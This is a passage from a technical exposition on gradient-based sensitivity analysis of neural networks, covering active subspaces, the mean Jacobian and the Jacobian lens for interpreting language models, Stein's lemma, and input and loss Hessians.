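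Every fully connected network is an index model whose A is the first weight matrix. If the first layer has 100 units and the input has 3,072 numbers, C has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues even before training. A small number of active directions is therefore evidence about training only if it is much smaller than the number of units in the first layer.

The converse also holds under mild conditions. *A near-stationary subspace for ridge approximation* (Constantine, Eftekhari and colleagues, 2016) proves that an eigenvalue is zero if and only if f is constant along that eigenvector wherever the sampling distribution puts inputs.

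### What a small eigenvalue guarantees

Trained networks rarely have eigenvalues of exactly zero, so ignoring directions with small eigenvalues usually introduces some error. To measure this error, let y be the coordinates of the input along the first k eigenvectors and z its coordinates along the rest. The best prediction of f from y alone is g(y), the average of f over all inputs with that y. Its mean squared error is the output variance that remains once y is known.

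To bound this error, Constantine, Dow and Wang use a Poincaré inequality, which formalises the idea that a function with small slopes cannot stray far from its average:

variance of h ≤ c · E‖∇h‖².

The constant c depends on the distribution of the inputs. For independent standard normal inputs it is 1. The bound takes three steps:

1. Hold y fixed and apply the inequality to f as a function of z. The variance of f around g(y) is at most c times the mean squared gradient in z.
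2. Average both sides over y.
3. The mean squared gradient in z is the sum of the mean squared derivatives along the trailing eigenvectors, which is λ_{k+1} + … + λ_d.

Hence

E[(f − g)²] ≤ c (λ_{k+1} + … + λ_d).

If the trailing eigenvalues add up to 0.01 and the inputs are standard normal, ignoring those directions causes a mean squared error of at most 0.01. The optimality proof above shows that no other choice of k directions makes this bound smaller.

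The 2013 paper took c to depend only on the overall distribution of the inputs. *Generalized bounds for active subspaces* (Teixeira Parente, Wallin and Wohlmuth, 2019) points out that this is wrong in general. Step 1 applies the inequality to the distribution of z for a given y, so each y has its own constant, and these constants may have no upper limit. For normal inputs with covariance matrix Σ, however, the largest eigenvalue of Σ works as the constant for every y.

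Teixeira Parente and colleagues show that c can grow without limit for exponentially distributed inputs, even though the exponential distribution satisfies a Poincaré inequality. Take two independent inputs, each with density e^(−x) for x ≥ 0, and let y measure their sum s. The joint density e^(−s) is constant along the line x₁ + x₂ = s, so the inputs on it are uniformly distributed over a segment of length √2·s. For a uniform distribution on a segment, c is the squared length divided by π², so here it is 2s²/π². They recover a bound for such cases, but its error shrinks more slowly as the trailing eigenvalues get smaller.

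For neural networks, the larger difficulty is that the data may form separate clusters. *A local approach to parameter space reduction for regression and classification tasks* (2021) lists distributions for which the bound holds, such as a uniform distribution on a bounded, connected region with a regular boundary, but the list does not include collections of photographs. A classifier might receive equal numbers of cat and dog photographs, in two clusters with a wide gap between them, and assign a "cat" probability of 0.999 to the cats and 0.001 to the dogs. The probabilities hardly change within either cluster, so every eigenvalue of C is close to zero. Yet the output variance is about 0.25, nearly the largest possible for a probability. If a few inputs connect the clusters, the inequality still holds, but with a very large c. Using logits instead of probabilities would avoid the flattening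 that softmax causes.

### What a large eigenvalue does not guarantee

The Poincaré inequality puts a ceiling on variance but no floor under it. Small slopes prevent large changes over the distribution, but steep slopes do not ensure them, because a function can rise and fall many times without getting anywhere. Consider

f(x) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂)

with independent standard normal inputs. The derivative in x₁ is 1 everywhere. The derivative in x₂ is 10 cos(1000x₂), whose square averages 100 × ½ = 50. The average product of the two derivatives is practically zero, so the eigenvectors of C are the two coordinate axes.

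| Direction | Eigenvalue of C | Output variance from this direction |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 50 | 0.00005 |

C ranks x₂ first by a factor of 50, though x₂ accounts for only 0.005 per cent of the output variance. An engineer who kept only the top direction would lose almost all of the variance. The Poincaré bound still holds, but the bound of 50 is a million times larger than the actual mean squared error from ignoring x₂, which is 0.00005.

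Zahm and colleagues give the general formulas. For independent standard normal inputs, a term a sin(ωx) contributes ½a²(1 − exp(−2ω²)) to the variance and ½a²ω²(1 + exp(−2ω²)) to the bound. At high frequencies the ratio of bound to variance is about ω². If several such terms have a² = 1/ω, with every ω at least 1, ranking the inputs by eigenvalue exactly reverses their ranking by variance. The method then makes the worst choice of k inputs, because it keeps the k that contribute least to the variance.

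A milder published case is f = 5x₁ + sin(10πx₂), from the 2016 paper on ridge approximation. The eigenvalue for x₁ is 25. For x₂, the paper gives 526.4 from numerical integration, but the formula above gives 493.5. Either way, C ranks x₂ first. Keeping only x₂ leaves a mean squared error of 25, compared with 0.5 for keeping only x₁. The paper proposes starting a search for the best direction from the active subspace. Here the search would probably never leave its starting point, because x₂ is a local minimum of the error.

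The proposal helped in another case in the same paper, where the function was the drag on an aircraft wing section with 18 numbers describing its shape. Searches that started from the active subspace fitted the training data better than those that started from random directions, but all the starting points led to roughly the same error on new shapes.

A flat spectrum can also mislead. If the frequency in the first example were 141 instead of 1,000, both eigenvalues of C would be about 1. This would suggest that f needs two directions, even though x₁ alone still explains nearly all of f's variation.

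C still describes small steps correctly. Starting from x₂ = 0, a step of 0.001 along x₂ changes the first example's output by 0.0084, about eight times as much as the same step along x₁. But the sine term changes the output by at most 0.02, so a step longer than 0.02 has more effect along x₁. The top eigenvector therefore suits an attacker limited to tiny perturbations, but it is not a reliable guide on its own to what drives the differences between outputs across a data set.

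The distinction matters more often when the slope changes quickly. Zahm and colleagues show that the variance bound is exact for a linear function with normal inputs. For a quadratic function xᵀAx/2 with symmetric A and standard normal inputs, C is A². Its leading eigenvectors minimise both the bound and the true error, and the bound is exactly twice the error. The method fails when f oscillates many times over the range of the inputs.

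To check whether the top direction w₁ determines most of the output, Constantine, Zaharatos and Campanelli recommend plotting f(x) against w₁ · x for a sample of inputs. If it does, the points lie close to a single curve. In the sine example, they would scatter with no clear pattern. The plot needs no derivatives beyond those already used to find w₁.

### Replacing derivatives with longer steps

Yue and Ökten (2023), in *The Global Active Subspace Method*, replace each derivative with a slope over a longer distance. They draw two inputs, z and v, independently from the same distribution. For each coordinate i, they replace zᵢ with vᵢ, record how much f changes, and divide by vᵢ − zᵢ. They average the outer products of these slope vectors to get a matrix that replaces C. They report that this method is more accurate than using C and less affected when f is noisy or not smooth.

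In the first sine example, this lowers the entry for x₂ from 50 to about 0.09 and leaves the entry for x₁ at 1, so the ranking is now right. But the entry for a sin(ωx) still grows with frequency, as about 0.89a²ω instead of ½a²ω². With a = 0.1 and ω = 1000, it is about 8.9, so x₂ ranks first again, though it contributes only 0.005 to the variance. This growth comes from pairs in which vᵢ is close to zᵢ, where the slope is nearly a derivative.

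Without the division by vᵢ − zᵢ, the diagonal entries would be 2σ² times the upper Sobol' indices, where σ² is the output variance. An input's upper Sobol' index is the share of the output variance that involves that input, alone or in combination with others. These indices rank the inputs in the sine example correctly at any frequency, but they apply to single inputs, not arbitrary directions.

The longer steps have two drawbacks. The eigenvalues no longer exactly equal the mean squared slopes along the eigenvectors, because the steps run only along the coordinate axes. Each pair of inputs also requires d + 1 function evaluations, or 3,073 for CIFAR-10 images, whereas automatic differentiation needs one reverse pass.

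### Comparison with principal components

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the inputs vary most, using the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix Σ. It doesn't use the output, so it can pick out directions that have no effect on f. Suppose x₁ has variance 100, x₂ has variance 1, and f = x₂. The first principal component points along x₁, which doesn't affect f, while the only eigenvector of C with a nonzero eigenvalue points along x₂. Computing the eigenvectors of C is equivalent to doing principal component analysis on the gradients without first subtracting their mean.

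The sampling distribution determines where the derivatives in C are taken, but C does not account for how far the inputs vary along each direction. If x₁ has variance 100, x₂ has variance 1, and f = x₁ + 2x₂, then x₂ has the larger derivative while x₁ contributes 25 times as much to the output variance. For normal inputs, Zahm and colleagues correct this by solving Cv = λΣ⁻¹v instead of Cv = λv, which measures each step relative to the spread of the inputs. For any f with bounded slope, they prove that the resulting error bound is at least as tight as the corresponding bound for principal components. They add that comparing two upper bounds does not show which method has the smaller error.

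### Inputs that are functions

A digital image samples a continuous picture on a grid, and as the grid becomes infinitely fine, the input becomes a function. *Active Subspaces in Infinite Dimension* (Kundu and Wycoff, 2025) defines C for such inputs, for example the velocity profile of a jet of fluid where it enters a channel. The output is still a single number, but the gradient at an input u is itself a function, so an inner product ⟨a, b⟩, typically the integral of a times b, replaces the dot product. C becomes an operator that turns a function h into E[⟨∇f, h⟩ ∇f].

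Most of the theory carries over if the mean squared length of the gradient is finite. Each eigenvalue is still the mean squared derivative along its eigenfunction. If all the eigenvalues after the first k are zero, f depends on its input only through k numbers. Averages over sampled gradients converge to C, and the error bound holds under a further assumption.

The eigenvalues must add up to a finite total, which infinitely many equal positive numbers cannot do, so the spectrum has to fall towards zero. Under this assumption, no function can be equally sensitive in every direction, as ‖x‖² is in finite dimensions. Falling eigenvalues on a very fine grid are therefore partly a consequence of finite total sensitivity, though they may fall slowly. In two of Kundu and Wycoff's three test problems, a plot along the two leading eigenfunctions captured most of the variation in the output. In the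 third, on the folding of flexible electronics, two eigenfunctions did not capture most of it.

They also warn that computing C for a few parameters that describe the input, instead of for the input itself, can give a different answer. Their example restricts the input to u = θ₁h₁ + (1 − θ₁)h₂ + θ₂h₃, where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are fixed functions, and takes f(u) = ⟨u, h₁⟩ + ⟨u, h₂⟩. They count two active directions in function space and one among the parameters. The function-space count should be one, because f is linear and its gradient is h₁ + h₂ at every input. The example still supports the warning. If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are perpendicular and of length 1, then f equals 1 whatever the parameters are. C then has no active direction in the parameters, because changing θ₁ or θ₂ never moves the input along h₁ + h₂, the direction f is sensitive to.

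## Averaging the Jacobian itself

Averaging JᵀJ shows how strongly the output responds to each input direction, but not which way the output moves. The mean Jacobian, J̄ = E[J], keeps that information. For a small step along v, J̄v is the average movement of the output per unit of step length. But movements in opposite directions cancel in this average.

### Consistent and varying effects

To see how the two averages are related, write the Jacobian at each input as J = J̄ + D, where D = J − J̄ is its deviation from the mean. Then

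JᵀJ = J̄ᵀJ̄ + J̄ᵀD + DᵀJ̄ + DᵀD.

J̄ is the same for every input and the deviations average to zero, so the two middle terms vanish in the average:

E[JᵀJ] = E[J]ᵀE[J] + E[(J − E[J])ᵀ(J − E[J])].

This is the matrix version of the rule that a mean square equals the squared mean plus the variance. For any direction v, the mean of ‖Jv‖² is ‖J̄v‖² plus the mean of ‖Dv‖². The matrix J̄ᵀJ̄ contains the effects that remain after averaging, and E[DᵀD] contains the effects that vary from input to input.

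In the previous section's example, the gradient was (3, 1) or (−3, 1) equally often, so J̄ᵀJ̄ = [[0, 0], [0, 1]] and E[DᵀD] = [[9, 0], [0, 0]]. The first input's effect appears only in the varying part, E[DᵀD].

A smooth function can lose an effect in the same way. Let f = x₁²/2, with x₁ distributed symmetrically around zero. The derivative is x₁, which is positive as often as it is negative, so its mean is zero. Its mean square is the variance of x₁. The mean derivative would therefore suggest that f is insensitive to the only input it depends on. Adding a weak linear term, f = x₁²/2 + 0.1x₂, gives these values for independent standard normal inputs:

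| Input | Mean derivative | Mean squared derivative | Output variance from this input |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The derivative with respect to x₁ averages to zero, so the mean gradient points along x₂, even though x₂ accounts for only 2 per cent of the output variance. This cancellation depends on the inputs as well as the function. If x₁ had a mean of 3, the mean derivative with respect to x₁ would also be 3.

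When a network has many outputs, responses can cancel without being exact opposites. If Jv points in an unrelated direction at each of N inputs, the average response is about 1/√N times as long as a typical one, which is about 3 per cent for 1,000 inputs.

The mean Jacobian J̄ may not resemble the Jacobian at any input. Suppose J rotates every step 60 degrees left at half of the inputs and 60 degrees right at the other half. Each Jacobian preserves the length of every step, but J̄ halves it. Ostrow and colleagues warn that averaging can greatly change singular values and vectors, and they illustrate this by plotting the top 100 singular values of mean and individual Jacobians in four open language models.

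### When each average is appropriate

The mean Jacobian J̄ is the right summary when you want to make the same change to many inputs and care which way the output moves. Adding εv to every input changes the average output by about εJ̄v. To raise the average of a score w · f, where w is a fixed vector of output weights, the best direction for a small step of fixed length is J̄ᵀw. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) derives this from the linearity of averages, since the mean of the gradients is the gradient of the mean score.

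E[JᵀJ] is the right summary for finding directions to ignore. If E[JᵀJ]v = 0, small steps along v have no first-order effect at almost any sampled input, whereas J̄v = 0 may only mean that the effects cancel across inputs. E[JᵀJ] also suits an attacker who can choose +v or −v separately for each image, because it then doesn't matter if v has opposite effects on different images.

A direction with a strong average effect also has a large mean squared effect, because ‖J̄v‖² never exceeds the mean of ‖Jv‖².

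### The Jacobian lens

The main current use of the mean Jacobian is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A lens translates a language model's inner activations into words. At its last layer, a transformer normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for every token. An older method, the logit lens, applies the same two operations to earlier layers, which works only if those layers represent concepts in the same way as the last one. The Jacobian lens first uses the mean Jacobian to translate an activation into the last layer's terms:

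J̄ = E[∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t)]

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J̄h)).

Here h(t) is the residual stream at the chosen layer and token position t, and h_final(t′) is the final-layer stream at the same position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over both positions and over 1,000 excerpts of 128 tokens each, which gave one square matrix per layer. Replacing J̄ with the identity matrix turns the method back into the logit lens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they used in most of their experiments, they differentiated the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because the last sometimes added noise to the results.

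A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to put a concept into words with the particular use of that concept in the prompt. Averaging over prompts is meant to isolate the general disposition. In the decomposition above, it keeps J̄ and discards D. The lens will therefore miss a concept whose effect on the output reverses from one context to another.

The lens also multiplies J̄ by the whole activation, although a derivative only describes the effect of small changes. There is therefore no mathematical guarantee that the resulting words describe the activation, and the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

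The quality of the lens depends somewhat on which texts and positions are included in the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, average the Jacobian separately within clusters of similar activations and combine the results with learned weights, which mostly discard the noisy clusters. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes the method, which uses eight clusters per layer.

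The lens can translate any vector in the residual stream, not only activations. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used it to study what single neurons add to the stream. They found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" both on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on prompts about who wrote one of the Gospels.

### Token vectors and singular vectors

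The lens assigns each token a direction, given by the token's row of W_U J̄. If w is the token's row in W_U, its lens vector is J̄ᵀw, the direction at the chosen layer that raises the token's score fastest on average (leaving aside the final normalisation). The lens vectors are not singular vectors, and they cannot all be perpendicular to each other as singular vectors are, because there are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream.

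Suppose J̄ = [[3, 0], [0, 1]] and w = (1, 2). The token vector is (3, 2), while the top singular vector of J̄ is (1, 0). Ostrow and colleagues give the general relation. If J̄ has singular values σᵢ, input directions vᵢ and output directions uᵢ, then

J̄ᵀw = σ₁(u₁ · w)v₁ + σ₂(u₂ · w)v₂ + …

A token vector is thus a mixture of the singular directions. A singular direction contributes a lot if its average effect on the final stream is strong and moves the stream towards that token.

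A singular value decomposition of J̄ would add a ranking of directions by their average effect on the final stream, and could reveal strong directions that don't correspond to any single token. Decomposing W_U J̄ instead would rank directions by their effect on all the token scores together. Since ‖W_U J̄v‖² is the sum of the squared dot products between v and every token vector, the top right singular vector of W_U J̄ is the unit vector v that maximizes this sum, which need not be close to any single token's vector.

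For language models, Ostrow and colleagues write ‖J̄v‖ as the product of the average length of the response, its consistency across later token positions, and its consistency across contexts. Both consistencies lie between 0 and 1. The top singular vector maximises this product, so a direction with a moderate but consistent effect can rank above one with a larger but less consistent effect.

They measured these factors on new text in four open models. The leading directions of J̄ were more consistent than random directions, and all three factors fell steadily with rank. The factors followed rank much less closely for principal components of the activations, although in Qwen3 14B the responses to these components were as large as those to the lens directions beyond rank five. The singular vectors maximise the product of the factors by definition on the texts used to compute J̄, so the test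 on new text mainly shows that an average computed on one sample of text carries over to another.

### Recovering unstated steps

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider, which neither the prompt nor the answer mentions. Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts like this one and compared how high the Jacobian lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens ranked those concepts. The tuned lens uses a linear map plus a constant, trained at each layer to predict the model's final output.

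The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions and word associations, but large for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and spelling errors. The tuned lens did worst. Because it is trained to predict the output, it tends to show the final answer at layers where the other lenses still show the intermediate concept. It found almost nothing on word associations and poetry, but the researchers took those readings at a full stop or a line break, where the next token has little to do with the concept. When they measured how well each lens predicted the model's next token, the tuned lens did best and the Jacobian lens worst.

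A lens could display the right word without finding the direction that later layers use. To test for this, the researchers changed the activations in two ways. In the first experiment, they removed the activation's component along the intermediate concept's vector. On two-step questions, doing this with the Jacobian lens changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as doing it with either of the other lenses.

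In the second experiment, they measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors the activation contained, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, swaps like this produced the answer implied by the new concept in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

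The spider vector might work only because it overlaps with the vector for "8". To test this, the researchers compared swaps of intermediate concepts with swaps of final answers at different depths. Swaps of intermediate concepts took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

Swaps worked much better for some kinds of concept than others. One experiment replaced a country, month, animal or number in questions about its properties, such as a country's capital or language. The new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, including 42 of the 48 for countries but none of those for numbers. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101. Most failures involved concepts whose lens vectors were only weakly present before the swap, so the model may represent numbers along directions that don't match their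 tokens.

### A small part of the activation with a large effect

These swaps show that lens vectors affect the output, but other directions representing the same concept might work equally well. To check, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without using the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then approximated each concept vector by a weighted sum of 16 token vectors, with no negative weights, called the lens component. It accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the concept vector's variance (its squared length).

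They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item using the lens component, the remainder or the plain token vectors, with all changes scaled to the same size. A trial succeeded if the new item reached the model's top five outputs. A similar experiment used 90 two-step questions, and a trial succeeded only if the implied answer came first. In that experiment, the lens component had 25 token vectors and typically accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variance.

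| What the swap used | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Lens component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers prevented later layers from writing the new concept back into the lens directions. The remainder then had almost no effect, so its earlier small effect seems to have passed through those directions.

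Scaling the two components to equal length affects how to interpret the 59 and 5 per cent. The lens component had 6.5 per cent of the squared length, or about a quarter of the length, so the scaling enlarged it nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The test therefore shows that lens directions have far more effect per unit of length, but not what share of the effect they have at their natural size.

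We should also expect directions chosen for their effect on output tokens to control which word the model names. The two-step questions are stronger evidence, because the swapped concept is not the answer. The small share of variance is not an objection, since variance measures how much activations differ along a direction rather than how later layers respond to it. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction with a large singular value in J̄ can account for almost none or almost all of the activation variance.

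Gurnee and colleagues also report that the lens directions matter for some tasks and not others. When they removed the ten most active token vectors at each position over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while predictions of ordinary text changed much less. When they replaced the "Spanish" vector with the "French" one as the model processed a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but still continued the passage in Spanish.

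### Stein's lemma

Under some conditions, one can compute a mean gradient without taking any derivatives. Suppose x is a single normally distributed number with mean μ and variance s², and let p be its density. The slope of the density is p′(x) = −(x − μ)p(x)/s². Integrating by parts gives

E[g′(x)] = ∫ g′p dx = −∫ gp′ dx = E[g(x)(x − μ)]/s²

for any smooth function g that doesn't grow too fast. This is Stein's lemma. For a normally distributed vector with covariance matrix Σ, it becomes

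E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹E[g(x)(x − μ)].

Now let x be an activation and g(x) the probability that the model's next word is "blackmail". The expectation on the right is the average probability of the word times μ_w − μ, where μ_w is the mean activation in contexts where the word comes next. The mean gradient therefore points along

Σ⁻¹(μ_w − μ),

a difference between two means, whitened by the inverse of the covariance matrix.

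Whitening removes differences that are due only to correlation. For example, if two activations have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and g depends only on the first, the difference in means is proportional to (1, 0.8). Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives a multiple of (1, 0), the direction of the gradient.

Gurnee and colleagues use this formula for words that consist of several tokens, such as "photosynthesis", which have no lens vector of their own. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that the word would naturally complete, then computed the whitened difference from the activations at the end of those passages. On 126 questions with an unstated intermediate concept, this "template lens" worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens got much worse as the number of tokens increased. Replacing the template for Tchaikovsky with the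 one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German.

The lemma's assumptions don't hold exactly in a language model:

- Activations are not normally distributed. Ostrow and colleagues point out that they have heavy tails and that a few are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Suppose x is close to −1 or +1 with equal probability, and g is 0 around −1 and 1 around +1. The gradient is zero at both places, but the lemma's formula gives 0.5.
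- The next word depends on activations at other positions too. If those activations are correlated with x, the difference in means includes their effects, which a derivative with respect to x would leave out.
- The Jacobian lens differentiates the final residual stream, while g is a probability, which depends on that stream through the unembedding and the softmax.

The template lens behaves partly like a fitted predictor. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer in early layers instead of the intermediate concept.

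The same formula gives the slope of the best linear fit to g, so if activations were normally distributed, the mean Jacobian would equal the coefficients from an ordinary regression of later activations on earlier ones. Yan and colleagues (2026) explain the Jacobian lens this way, but Ostrow and colleagues reject their analysis because it relies on the normal distribution.

### Outside review and replications

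Anthropic invited the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda to review the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda says there is compelling evidence that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and calls the lens a "useful (but limited) tool". He thinks it is better for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them.

Nanda and two colleagues repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens averaged over only 25 text excerpts. For some prompts, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, which weakens the timing argument for that model. Nanda also notes that when the average includes only effects on the current position, the Jacobian lens does only slightly better than the logit lens on the quantitative tests. Much of its advantage on these tests seems to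 come from including effects on later tokens.

*JLence*, an independent reimplementation, covers four models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights and reproduces five of six main findings. When Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, was asked for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" reached the top of the Jacobian lens's ranking at layer 25 and the logit lens's ranking at layer 31. Swapping France for China changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency.

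Selectivity was the finding that did not replicate. In Gemma 2 9B, the France–China swap also changed the model's answer for the capital of Germany to Beijing, and the Spanish–French swap made the model continue a Spanish passage in French. Removing the top 40 singular directions of the averaged Jacobian lowered the multi-step reasoning score by 35.6 per cent, but removing random directions lowered it by 31.8 per cent.

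This ablation removed a fixed set of singular directions, whereas Gurnee and colleagues removed the token vectors active at each position. *JLence* also tried removing the active token vectors in the two Qwen models, and that did not selectively damage reasoning either. Selectivity may appear only in larger models. The swaps may also have been too strong. Neuronpedia, which offers ready-made Jacobian lenses for 36 open models, found that swaps easily overshoot in smaller models and work better there when applied to fewer layers.

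## Curvature: the input Hessian and the Fisher matrix

Averages of J and JᵀJ use only first derivatives, which give the rate at which the output changes with the input. Second derivatives describe how that rate changes as the input moves. For a single output f, the input Hessian H is the d-by-d matrix with entries Hᵢⱼ = ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

A small step δ changes the gradient by about Hδ. Because H is symmetric, it has d perpendicular eigenvectors. A step along one of them changes the gradient along that same eigenvector, by λ times the step, where λ is the eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with the largest |λ| are therefore the directions in which the gradient changes fastest. The output itself follows

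f(x + εv) ≈ f(x) + ε∇f · v + ½ε²vᵀHv,

and for a unit eigenvector vᵀHv = λ. If λ is positive, f bends upward along v, and if λ is negative, it bends downward. The eigenvalues of JᵀJ have no such signs.

A function can curve strongly along a direction without being very sensitive to it. At the origin, f = 10x₁ + x₂² has gradient (10, 0), and its only nonzero Hessian eigenvalue is 2, with its eigenvector along x₂. A step of 0.1 from the origin changes f by 1 if taken along x₁ and by 0.01 if taken along x₂.

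### What the Hessian adds

Let f = x₁x₂, where the inputs are independent with mean zero and variance 1. The gradient is (x₂, x₁), so

C = [[E[x₂²], E[x₁x₂]], [E[x₁x₂], E[x₁²]]] = [[1, 0], [0, 1]].

C does not rank any direction above another, and the mean gradient is zero. But the Hessian is [[0, 1], [1, 0]] at every input. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −1. From the origin, f increases when both inputs move in the same direction and decreases when they move in opposite directions.

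C misses this because it squares the curvature. For a quadratic function of such inputs, C equals H², so eigenvalues of 1 and −1 both become 1. The Hessian separates the two directions by sign, but it doesn't rank them by strength either, because their eigenvalues have the same magnitude.

The off-diagonal 1 also shows that the inputs interact, meaning that the effect of each depends on the value of the other. *H-Sets* (2026), a method for image classifiers, uses input Hessians to find sets of interacting features. Integrated Hessians, by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, gives every pair of inputs a score by integrating second derivatives along paths from a baseline input x′ to x. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), these scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

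*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) obtains the same scores by dividing the output among the inputs and then dividing each share again. For the product with a baseline of zero, the first division gives each input half of f, and the second gives a quarter of f to each of the pairs (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2). The pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2) therefore receive half of the total, although ∂²f/∂x₁² and ∂²f/∂x₂² are both zero. Because the scores account for the whole output, they do not directly measure curvature.

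### Why the logits of a ReLU network have no Hessian

Within a region of inputs that leave the same ReLU units on, each logit has a constant gradient, so its Hessian is zero. Where two regions meet, the gradient usually jumps and the second derivative doesn't exist, but these boundaries have zero volume. So every logit's Hessian is zero almost everywhere. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) generalizes this result to networks with branching connections, provided every layer is locally linear.

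Such a network can still curve over longer distances. If trained to approximate x₁x₂, it could match the product closely with many small linear pieces, but its Hessian within each piece would be zero instead of [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. The interaction between x₁ and x₂ would appear only where the gradient changes between pieces.

One can detect the jumps by comparing gradients a finite distance apart. The function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has slope −1 on the left of zero and 1 on the right. Dividing the change in slope by the distance h between two points on either side gives 2/h, so the estimated curvature depends on h. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, chose finite steps because they wanted the curvature over the distances that matter for attacks.

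Transformers usually have smooth activation functions, and their attention layers multiply activations together, so their logits do have nonzero Hessians.

### Principal Hessian directions

Averaging the Hessian over inputs gives H̄ = E[H]. Li (1992), in *On Principal Hessian Directions for Data Visualization and Dimension Reduction*, showed how to estimate it for normally distributed inputs without taking derivatives. Applying Stein's lemma twice gives

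H̄ = Σ⁻¹ E[(f − E[f])(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ] Σ⁻¹,

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the inputs. The principal Hessian directions are the eigenvectors of H̄ with the largest absolute eigenvalues. Statisticians can compute them from a table of inputs and noisy responses, without knowing f. For the product example, the off-diagonal entry is E[x₁²x₂²] = 1 and the diagonal entries are zero, which matches the true Hessian.

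If f depends on the input only through a few linear combinations, f = h(Ax), then H̄ = AᵀE[∇²h]A. As with C, the eigenvectors of H̄ with nonzero eigenvalues all lie in the row space of A.

The formula also accounts for jumps in the gradient of a ReLU network. For f = |x| with a standard normal input, the second derivative is zero wherever it exists, but the formula gives E[|x|(x² − 1)] = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. Bruna and Hsu (2025) point out in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* that methods of this kind need only weak derivatives, which include such jumps.

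When the Hessian is averaged over inputs, curvatures of opposite sign can cancel, as derivatives of opposite sign can in the mean Jacobian. The table gives the averages for three functions of a standard normal input z.

| f | Mean derivative | Mean second derivative | C (mean squared derivative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| z² | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| z³ − 3z | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Bruna and Hsu use the last function as an example that both signed averages miss. C detects all three, but computing it requires derivatives, and it loses the signs.

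Cook (1998), in *Principal hessian directions revisited*, describes Li's method as one for finding directions that capture curvature. Linear terms in f don't affect H̄, so one can subtract the best linear fit from the responses before applying the formula. Prendergast and Smith (2007), in *Sensitivity of principal Hessian direction analysis*, show that this leaves H̄ unchanged but can make the estimate more robust to outliers. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and an outlier lies perpendicular to every direction that f depends on. To first order, the outlier doesn't tilt the directions estimated after subtraction. Without subtraction, it tilts each estimated direction along which f has a linear trend, in proportion to the outlier's distance from the mean.

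### The Hessian of the loss

The loss of a ReLU classifier can have a nonzero Hessian even though the logits are piecewise linear in the input, because the softmax is curved. As before, p is the vector of probabilities, e marks the correct class and S = diag(p) − ppᵀ. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is Jᵀ(p − e), and both factors depend on the input. The derivative of p is SJ, and the derivative of J consists of the Hessians of the logits zₖ.

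The product rule then gives

H = JᵀSJ + Σₖ (pₖ − eₖ)∇²zₖ.

For a ReLU network, the second term vanishes, leaving H = JᵀSJ. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) derived this closed form in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) notes that the same decomposition holds for derivatives with respect to the weights.

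The first term has a simple meaning. A small step along v changes the logits in proportion to a = Jv, and

vᵀJᵀSJv = Σₖ pₖaₖ² − (Σₖ pₖaₖ)².

This is the variance of the logit changes when each class k has probability pₖ. It can't be negative, so within one region the loss of a ReLU network never curves downward. The variance is zero if all the logits rise equally, so the rank of S is at most the number of classes minus one, as *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The same limit applies to the rank of JᵀSJ.

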